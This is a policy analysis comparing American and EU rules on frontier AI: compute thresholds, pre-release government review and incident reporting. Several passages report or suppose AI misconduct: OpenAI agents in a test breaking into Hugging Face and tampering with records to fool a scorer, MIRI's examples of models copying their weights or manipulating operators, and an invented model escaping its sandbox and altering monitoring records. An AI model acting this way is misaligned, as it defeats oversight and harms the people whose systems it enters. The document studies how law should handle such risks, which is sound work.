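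The state laws don't explain what they mean by "evading the control" of the developer or user, and rely on the casualty and damage figures to screen out small failures. They separately define a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. Loss of control and theft of the weights qualify only if they cause death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for both. This is better for theft, because the harm from stolen weights may come months later, when a report is no longer much help.

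The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the difference, assuming the models involved were above the compute line. Under the FRONTIER Act, losing control of the model would be enough, even without injuries. Under the state definitions, the loss of control would not in itself be a critical safety incident, because there were no known injuries. The break-in might still fit another state category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That category excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tampered with records to fool a scorer they believed was watching, but the company could dispute whether the scorer was part of its monitoring and whether the tampering raised the risk of a catastrophe.

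### Four developers

Three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A fourth, Dogwood, uses distillation, training a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one supplied by another company. Dogwood's own training took 5 × 10^25 operations. All four models are about equally capable and available throughout the United States and the European Union. Each company's annual revenue has been steady for three years.

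| Developer | Annual revenue | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $60 million | Covered, lower tier | Large if it has spent $1 billion on AI | Covered | Covered |
| Birch | $600 million | Covered, upper tier | Large if it has spent $1 billion on AI | Covered | Covered |
| Cedar | $6 billion | Covered, upper tier | Very large if it has spent $10 billion on AI; large if it has spent $1 billion | Covered | Covered |
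| Dogwood | $10 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered unless it rebuts the presumption |

In the three states, only Birch and Cedar would have to write a safety plan. Alder would still have to publish basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the states' thresholds "materially identical" in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's rules start on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will not require safety plans until a year later. New York also requires a link to the state, but this excludes few commercial models because operating partly in the state is enough. It exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

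The FRONTIER Act's tiers are harder to apply because each depends on both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. The lower revenue figure averages less than $17 million a year, which Alder easily exceeds. The June 2026 draft had used $500 million. Whether Alder is covered then depends on whether it has spent $1 billion, which is possible but not certain for a company that has trained one model of this size. Birch has taken in $1.8 billion over the period, well short of the very large tier, whose members would face assessments by licensed auditors. Cedar has taken in $18 billion, so whether it belongs in that tier depends on its spending.

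An investor-funded company with no revenue could spend $15 billion on AI without falling into either of the bill's tiers, because both tiers also require a minimum revenue. The states' laws would not cover it either, since their revenue threshold is even higher. Both the states and the bill count the revenue of affiliates, so an established technology company could not avoid coverage by moving its research into a subsidiary with no income.

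Dogwood has the most money of the four and a model as capable as the others, yet no American text covers it. The rule on fine-tuning probably does not apply, because Dogwood trained a new model rather than modifying an existing one. If Dogwood had also trained the larger model, it would be a large frontier developer in all three states. Even then, its safety plan would only need to cover its frontier models, which would not include the distilled one.

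In Europe, 5 × 10^25 is five times the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. Dogwood could contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). It would struggle to show this with a model as capable as Cedar's.

### Is compute the right trigger?

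The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can tell whether the law covers it before training a model. Testing a model's abilities is slower and requires a finished model. California's statute requires the state's technology department, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether developers can determine their status in advance, how simple that is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold also excludes nearly every university and start-up, since they cannot afford enough compute to cross it.

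But the danger comes from what a model can do, and over time better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computing power. If the amount required halved every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take 2.5 × 10^25 after two years. After four years it would take about 6 × 10^24, which is also below the EU's threshold.

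Distillation has a similar effect without any new algorithm, because the student model benefits from computing power that somebody else used. A third problem is reasoning at run time, when a model works through a question at length before it answers or acts. The computing power used to teach a model to reason counts towards the total, but the computing power it later uses on a task does not. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines "computing power" to include the resources used to run a model, but its threshold applies to the power with which a system "was trained", so the wider definition seems to change nothing.

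The American laws and bills are also weak on small specialised models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois's threshold mirrors the one in President Biden's executive order. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which none of these laws and bills kept. The Romney bill did mention models designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work, but only those trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it too would not have covered the small program that designed toxic molecules in 2022.

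Lawmakers could instead set the threshold by how much a model cost to train. New York's legislature at first required compute costs above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations, but dropped the cost test when it adopted California's approach, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Cost has the same defects as compute, and it also depends on what a developer pays for chips and electricity. Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and it works reasonably well for deciding how much paperwork to demand because it indicates who can afford to comply. But it is a poor measure of risk, since Alder's model could do as much damage as Cedar's.

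The EU has a trigger based on capability, which addresses the danger directly. The European Commission's *Article 51* lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 operations, provided its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces some of the factors to consider, such as the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A similar power in the US would let a regulator cover Dogwood.

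Such a power makes life less predictable for developers. A company could follow the compute rule and still learn after release that it has new duties. A fixed test score would be more certain, but it would become outdated quickly, as the expert-level hacking challenges did. The most sensible arrangement is probably to use compute to decide who must test, and to let a regulator add a smaller model when there is good evidence about what that model can do. Europe's rules come close to this. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, but it left the solution to future legislation.

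### Who can change the thresholds?

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the EU's figure of 10^25 as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, and explains that the models it covers may change as the technology advances and society adapts. A clause reproduced by Mishcon de Reya requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, up or down, when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

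In the United States, most of these laws and bills leave changes to the definitions to legislators. California's technology department must recommend any changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can enact them. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. The agencies in charge in New York and Illinois are asked to suggest updates in annual reports, the first due in 2028 and 2029. New York's agency can issue rules to implement the law, but the statute doesn't expressly allow it to change the compute or revenue thresholds. The Romney bill would have required the commerce secretary to advise Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary write a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

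The FRONTIER Act is the only American text here that lets an official change the thresholds alone. An under secretary of commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The official could release companies that had fallen behind the frontier, but only Congress could extend the bill to cover Dogwood.

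## How would government review before a model's release work?

A government has its best chance of stopping a dangerous model before release, while the developer still holds the only copy. In April 2024, Senator Romney and his colleagues proposed a framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), that would begin oversight with the chips and continue through development and deployment. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would vet their customers, particularly foreign ones, and report big purchases or heavy use to an oversight body. A developer would notify the same body before training a frontier model, and would then have to build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats and protect the model from theft.

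The developer would need a licence to release the model, and the tier of licence would depend on the model's risk. A low-risk model could be released with downloadable weights, while the oversight body might license a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use. In either case, the body could consider only whether the safeguards against the four threats were sufficient.

The senators did not settle who would conduct the review, but they offered four options. The first was a new committee of existing agencies, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. The second was the Commerce Department, because it contains both the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the bureau that controls exports. The third was the Energy Department, which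 had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience keeping nuclear secrets. The fourth was a new agency, on the grounds that the risks did not fit any existing one. A new agency would have had the clearest mission, but it would have had to hire all its staff while the models kept improving.

### The steps in S. 5616

The senators chose the Commerce Department when they turned the framework into a bill, S. 5616, in December 2024. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, led by a Senate-confirmed official. Eight other agencies would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more, which keeps part of the committee idea. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules on appointment and pay, which could help it compete with AI companies for specialists. It would need experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity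 and physics, but the bill doesn't list chemistry, although chemical weapons are among the risks the office would review.

The bill's rules on hardware are weaker than the framework's. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have to identify foreign customers, find out who ultimately owned them and where they would use the product, keep the records and report suspicious cases. But the bill counts any company organised under American law as a "United States person". A foreign buyer could therefore set up a company in Delaware, and the seller would have no duty under these rules to ask who owned it.

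Owners of data centres would have to report any site with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15. At full use, such a site would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real sites fall well short of full use, and at an assumed 40% the same training run would take about 29 days. At the same rate of use, a site with a tenth of the capacity could train the same model in nine or ten months, and its owner would not have to report it. The reports would contain only the owner's name and the site's location. The senators had dropped the framework's provision for notice before training, so the office would not know what anyone was training at these sites.

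During development, companies would have to follow federal standards for red-teaming, or attacking their own models to find faults. These standards could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. They would also apply to the choice of training data, so the office could, for example, tell developers how to screen out papers on making viruses more dangerous. A second set of standards would cover protecting model weights from theft.

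Before release, the developer would run an evaluation designed by the reviewing office and send in the results. Senator Maggie Hassan's office calls this a "take-home test". The under secretary in charge of the reviewing office could then choose whether to open a review. In a review, officials would mark the results against a standard rubric, decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, and check that it had followed the other rules. They could demand any other material they considered necessary.

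If the review found risks to national security that the developer had not sufficiently reduced, the under secretary could prohibit the release, with an explanation. The developer could fix the model and ask for another review, or appeal to the commerce secretary. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company whose model gave novices real help with a toxin, took 30 days to improve its filter. It then failed the second review and appealed at once. If every official used all the time allowed, the case would proceed as follows.

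| Day | Event | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The office accepts Larkspur's notice | None |
| 90 | The under secretary completes the review | 90 days |
| 95 | Larkspur learns that it may not release the model | 5 days |
| 125 | Larkspur requests a second review | None |
| 215 | The under secretary completes the second review | 90 days |
| 220 | Larkspur learns that the prohibition stands | 5 days |
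| 310 | The commerce secretary decides the appeal | 90 days |

That is about ten months. It could take longer, because the first 90 days start when the office accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Other breaches, such as skipping the evaluation, would bring fines of up to $1 million a day. A company that stayed in breach for a year could owe $365 million, which is comparable to the cost of training a leading model. The bill authorised a modest $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending law.

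### Baseline risk

The evaluation would measure how much a model increased CBRN and cyber risks above a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do without a covered frontier model. The baseline therefore includes help from models below the threshold, which keep improving.

Suppose, for example, that 5 novices in 100 could complete a dangerous task with textbooks and a search engine, 20 could with the best model the bill doesn't cover, and 30 could with a new model under review. The new model adds 25 compared with textbooks and a search engine, but only 10 by the bill's measure. If a year later 28 could complete the task with the best model the bill doesn't cover, a new model identical to the first would add only 2. It would look much safer in the review, although it would be just as capable and more people could do the dangerous task without it.

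In its May 2024 letter to the senators, MIRI cited research finding that the computing power needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who stayed just under 10^26 operations could match a model that had taken nearly 8 × 10^26 two years earlier.

Measuring risk this way suits a decision about a single release, because if anyone can already download equally good help, prohibiting one more model does its developer great harm and removes little danger. But the test does not detect a rise in the general level of danger, and the office could do nothing about uncovered models causing that rise except recommend a new definition to Congress.

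The bill also doesn't define the "person" in its baseline. A trained virologist can do far more without AI than a beginner can, so the same model may help the beginner a lot and the virologist not at all. The comparison is even harder for cyberattacks, because the model may do the work itself. A model as skilled as a human hacker adds little to what that hacker can do in a day, but an attacker could run a thousand copies of it at once. The office would have had to settle these points when it designed the evaluation, and its choices might have determined the outcome in more cases than the rubric did.

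### Could a developer release the model during the review?

As the bill stands, a developer could release a model without waiting for the office's answer. It would have to evaluate the model, notify the office and submit its findings before release, but the bill doesn't set how long before. Release becomes unlawful only once the under secretary has prohibited it, so Larkspur could send its notice on Monday and open the model to customers on Tuesday. The sponsors advertised a "presumption of approval". That phrase isn't in the bill's provisions, but the lack of a waiting period has much the same effect.

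If the under secretary prohibited the model three months later, Larkspur would probably have to close the service, because the bill defines "deploy" to include providing access to a model as well as releasing it. If Larkspur had posted the weights on Tuesday, the prohibition would come too late. The commerce secretary could probably solve this without new legislation, since the bill lets the secretary set timelines for the required evaluation and notice. A rule requiring notice at least 95 days before release would give the office time to finish and report its decision.

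Two other drafting flaws would have caused trouble. The under secretary could open a first review only after receiving a notice. If a developer never sent one, it would face daily fines and the attorney general could take it to court, but the under secretary would have no review on which to base a prohibition. The bill also defines a covered model as one that "is accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, that excludes models that nobody outside the company can use yet, which are the ones a review before release should examine. A court would probably have followed the bill's evident purpose rather than its literal wording.

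Developers' main objection to a 90-day review is the delay. Epoch AI found that the leading AI model kept its lead for a median of about 49 days, so a company that waited the full 90 days could expect to find a stronger rival on the market by the time the review ended. The bill would not force the company to wait, but a careful one might, because withdrawing a product that customers depend on could cost more than releasing it late.

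The comparison overstates the harm in one respect. If every leading developer faced the same review, each would lose about the same amount of time and their ranking would hardly change. The bill also covered foreign models that Americans could use, so a foreign rival could not avoid the review and keep its American customers. Companies just below the compute threshold and those selling only abroad would gain. Users would still wait up to three months longer for a better model, as would companies hoping to use it to repair their own software.

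A shorter time limit would reduce these drawbacks, but the office would have less time to find anything. MIRI warned that nobody yet knows how to be sure a test has revealed everything a model can do. The AI Security Institute's experience supports this warning, because a second version of Mythos Preview, with the same name as the first, did much better. A review of any length examines the model only as it is at the time, and S. 5616 has no explicit rule on whether a later upgrade needs another review.

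### The narrow remit and MIRI's objection

The senators gave partly economic reasons for covering only CBRN and cyber risks. According to the Office of Senator Jack Reed, they wanted new rules to protect America's competitive edge and avoid discouraging innovation. The bill adds that requirements should not keep new companies out.

A narrow remit also limits how the official who holds the veto can use it. An under secretary who could prohibit a model for harming "society" could block a chatbot because the president disliked its politics. That would be much harder if the under secretary had to show that the risk of a nerve-agent attack had not been reduced enough. A narrow remit makes staffing easier too, because the government already employs people who understand pathogens, reactors and computer intrusions, and has fewer who could judge what level of bias is acceptable.

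MIRI wanted the senators to add loss of control to the review, but did not ask them to add bias or effects on jobs. Its examples of what it called risk from model autonomy included a model launching a cyberattack to obtain resources, copying its own weights to another computer, or manipulating the people operating it. These things can happen during training or internal testing, so MIRI wanted evaluations during development as well as before release, and security measures designed to prevent both the theft of a model and its escape.

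Tests for autonomy would be harder to design than tests for misuse, as MIRI acknowledged. Experts can test for misuse by listing the most dangerous acts and checking whether a novice with the model manages any of them, but to test for autonomy they would need to know everything the model can do, including things no expert thought to list. In 2024 that was a fair reason to be cautious about letting an official veto a release over autonomy, since neither the official nor the developer would have known what counted as a pass.

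The break-in at Hugging Face has made the omission more serious. OpenAI's agents did it during a test, before S. 5616 would have required any notice. An evaluation of cyber skills might have shown that the models could break into a company, but not that they would do so unasked. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists loss of control alongside cyber and CBRN threats among the risks that a federal law should address. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these include confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government.

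The senators' case for a short list of harms is still sound, but loss of control belongs on the list. A law could require developers to test for it from training onwards and report the results, but not let the government prohibit a model on that ground until a reliable test exists.

MIRI also objected to letting companies assess themselves, and wanted the law to require external audits of safety and security. S. 5616 would have only partly met this objection, because government officials would have designed the test and evaluated the results, but the company would have run the test unsupervised. The office could probably have requested the model itself as "additional materials", though the bill does not explicitly require it to run its own tests.

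### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

S. 5616 lapsed in January 2025. That September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a different approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Energy Department would test models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the department's evaluation programme and provide whatever it requested, which could include the code, training data and weights. Government teams would attack the models with resources like those of a real adversary, and some of the tests would be classified. A company that did not comply could not deploy its model commercially and would owe at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum penalty under S. 5616.

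The bill has stricter rules than S. 5616 on participation in testing, but is more lenient about the results. A company would break the law by refusing to take part, though no clause automatically bars a model that performs badly. Instead, the energy secretary would use the results to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, possibly with licences. The programme would therefore mainly gather evidence, which suits a field with no agreed pass mark. However, if testers found an urgent danger in the first year, they would have to rely on other laws or on the company to act voluntarily. The bill does meet MIRI's objection, because its testers would look for loss of control and scheming as well as weapons.

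In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The ATOMIC Act, a House bill from July 2026, applies the same method to nuclear risks alone. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, it would require companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years to give the Energy Department secure access to their systems. The national laboratories would check whether a model produced sensitive nuclear information, got around its safeguards or behaved deceptively. A spending threshold is simpler than a compute threshold, and it would cover a rich company that had distilled its model from someone else's.

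### The voluntary route

No federal law currently requires a developer to show the government a model before release. Some developers do so by agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. CAISI can examine models from the main American developers, but it can't demand access to one or delay its release.

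President Trump added a second voluntary review on 2 June 2026. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the NSA decide which models are "covered frontier models". The NSA uses a classified test of a model's hacking ability and doesn't consider compute or knowledge of biology or chemistry. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

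The 30 days in the order end when the model is released to the other trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. News reports often describe them as a period before public release. Under its terms, the order cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence, and it provides for no consequence if the government finds a problem. If the NSA concluded on the last day that a model was too dangerous, it could warn the developer, but the order would give it no power to stop the release.

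The main dispute was over the length of the review. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, the same as S. 5616, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump put off signing that draft because he worried it would weaken American companies against Chinese competitors. A leading model typically keeps its lead for seven weeks, so companies have less reason to refuse a 30-day review than a longer one.

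Companies may also accept a voluntary review for reasons the order doesn't mention. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* concludes that the administration wanted voluntary participation to produce a result similar to compulsory approval. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the government could use its say over early access against companies it was quarrelling with. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which quotes him, notes that the Defense Department had recently labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic had sued. A company that sells to the government, or hopes to, may not feel free to decline. S. 5616 was formally more coercive, but it would have given a company an explanation, a deadline and an appeal.

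Outsiders can't easily judge how the new review works. The administration finished the detailed rules by early August, a few weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the administration had still not published them on 10 September. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train a model to pass them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure or to the criteria for choosing partners.

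The order also lets the NSA set the standard and decide who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and do not depend on developers for money, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would add time to a short review, but it could begin without an act of Congress.

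CAISI has had setbacks during the same months. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). Critics fear that politics will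 now affect the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

The centre still produces technical work. In October it and the company Scale AI released DualChem, 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Results like these could help an official judge a model's safeguards, but they would not supply the baseline that S. 5616 called for, which would require people to attempt the same work without the model.

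On the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI asked the government to go further and require CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suspects a commercial motive alongside the concern for safety, since large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones and the rule might shut out cheap Chinese models. CAISI could hardly do this testing on its present budget. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would write the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The annual sum is ten times CAISI's current budget and double what the senators set aside for their review office in 2024.

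## How do the laws already enacted work?

The laws in the American states and the European Union rely on safety plans that developers write themselves. A developer must explain how it will find and handle catastrophic risks, follow its plan, report on each new model and tell the authorities about safety incidents. It doesn't need government approval to release a frontier model, but officials can punish it for breaking the plan or making false statements. California also protects employees who raise concerns.

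### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and only developers in the upper revenue tier must write a safety plan. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the plan to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- following national and international standards and accepted industry practice;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
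- reducing the risks that the tests reveal;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- having outsiders assess the risks and safeguards;
- updating the plan, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
- protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by staff;
- detecting and responding to safety incidents;
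- making sure that staff carry out the plan;
- managing the risks of the company's own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight.

The statute does not fix the content of any of these. For example, a company has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum, and a plan to use them rarely would probably comply. The company must review the plan every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need permission to weaken a promise.

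Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report covers matters such as the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outsiders were involved. Developers can include all this in the system card they would publish anyway. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full text for five years. The report can be published at the same time as the model is released, so officials and the public get no time to object beforehand.

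Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models nobody outside the company can use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule, and they stay confidential.

Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers that the statute doesn't define "discover". If an engineer notices strange network traffic on 1 May, but managers only work out on 20 May that a model caused it, the 15-day deadline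 could be 16 May or 4 June. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its models badly also gets more time to report.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not cover contractors or most engineers, though other California laws may protect them. A company may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such warnings. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

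Only the attorney general can enforce the rest of the statute. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that members of the public cannot sue over breaches of these provisions. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its plan, or does not follow the plan. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. The statute also does not let any official suspend a model.

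### What New York does differently

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final version as closely tracking California's statute. Both laws require a safety plan, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. They differ mainly in how quickly companies must report and who supervises them.

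In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. California's usual deadline is 15 days. When Hochul signed the first version of New York's law, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, from the governor's office, said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. This wording has the same weakness as "discover", since a slow internal investigation can delay the deadline.

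Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers and has for years required them to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. DIGIT can write rules, so it has more room than OES to fill gaps in the law. In September 2026 it made its first full-time hire, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT, which must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives.

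Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register. They must file a disclosure statement at least every two years and pay fees towards the cost of supervision. The state has opened an online portal for this, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the registration deadline. The office learns from registration which companies it must supervise, which matters because outsiders often cannot find out how much compute a company has used.

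The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Polk, DIGIT and the attorney general each enforce certain parts of the act, and DIGIT may accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of the incident reports it requires. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees would have to rely on New York's general labour law.

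New York is also building some capacity to judge what companies send it. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in funding will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the safety plans. That is more than five times CAISI's annual budget, although the $55 million is not an annual sum. The centre can criticise a weak plan, but the act doesn't give the centre or DIGIT the power to reject one.

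### The European Union's route

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for the provider of a model with systemic risk and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find faults, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market by then.

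The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

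That chapter requires a company to follow a fixed sequence of steps for each model, starting with identifying risks. The company must always consider four: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers. American laws on catastrophic risk leave out harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose, and describe how each could lead to harm.

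It then analyses each risk by testing the model with roughly the tools and skill a real attacker would have, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators too, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or it cannot find anyone qualified.

Finally, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must have written its criteria down in advance, usually as measurable tiers of capability, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do now. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests miss things and models improve after release. Suppose a company will not release a model that lets more than 20% of novices complete a dangerous task. If 18% succeed in its test and the margin is five percentage points, the model fails. The company must then either add safeguards and repeat the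 analysis, or restrict the model or hold it back.

The company explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, generally by the time of release. This report is much fuller than the summaries that SB 53 requires companies to publish, but the public may see only a shortened version, and only where publication helps to manage the risks. Californian officials receive no comparable document, so they can't question a company's reasoning the way the AI Office can.

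Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can fine a company up to €15 million or, if the company's worldwide annual turnover is above €500 million, up to 3% of that turnover. The Commission sent requests for information that same month, and it can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer to such a request.

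### One escape under three laws

Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, now has a turnover of €2 billion and sells its model in California, New York and the EU. On Monday 1 March 2027, a new version of the model breaks out of its test environment. It gets into a small software company's servers, copies some files, and alters Larkspur's monitoring records to hide what it has done. Nobody is hurt. Larkspur's staff find the altered records at 9 a.m. on Wednesday and realise at once what happened.

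In California and New York, the escape alone is not reportable, because nobody was hurt. The altered records may make the incident reportable under the category for models that deceive their developers, but Larkspur's lawyers could argue that copying files from a small company does not show the increased catastrophic risk the category requires. If they are right, Larkspur does not have to file an incident report in either state, and the escape might appear only in the next confidential summary of internal risks.

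The Code of Practice sets its reporting deadlines by type of harm, and lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately from deaths and injuries. Larkspur would have five days to send the AI Office a first report. It would then have to send an update at least every four weeks until the matter was resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Larkspur could also object that the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and that it had not released this version. This objection is weak because the Commission treats further development of a model as part of the same model's life. It would be stronger for a research model that Larkspur never meant to sell.

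| | Deadline if nobody is hurt | Deadline in a more dangerous case | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 18 March, to OES, if the deception category applies | 9 a.m. on 4 March, if the incident qualifies and lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | 9 a.m. on 6 March, to DIGIT, if the deception category applies | 9 a.m. on 4 March, on the same conditions | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
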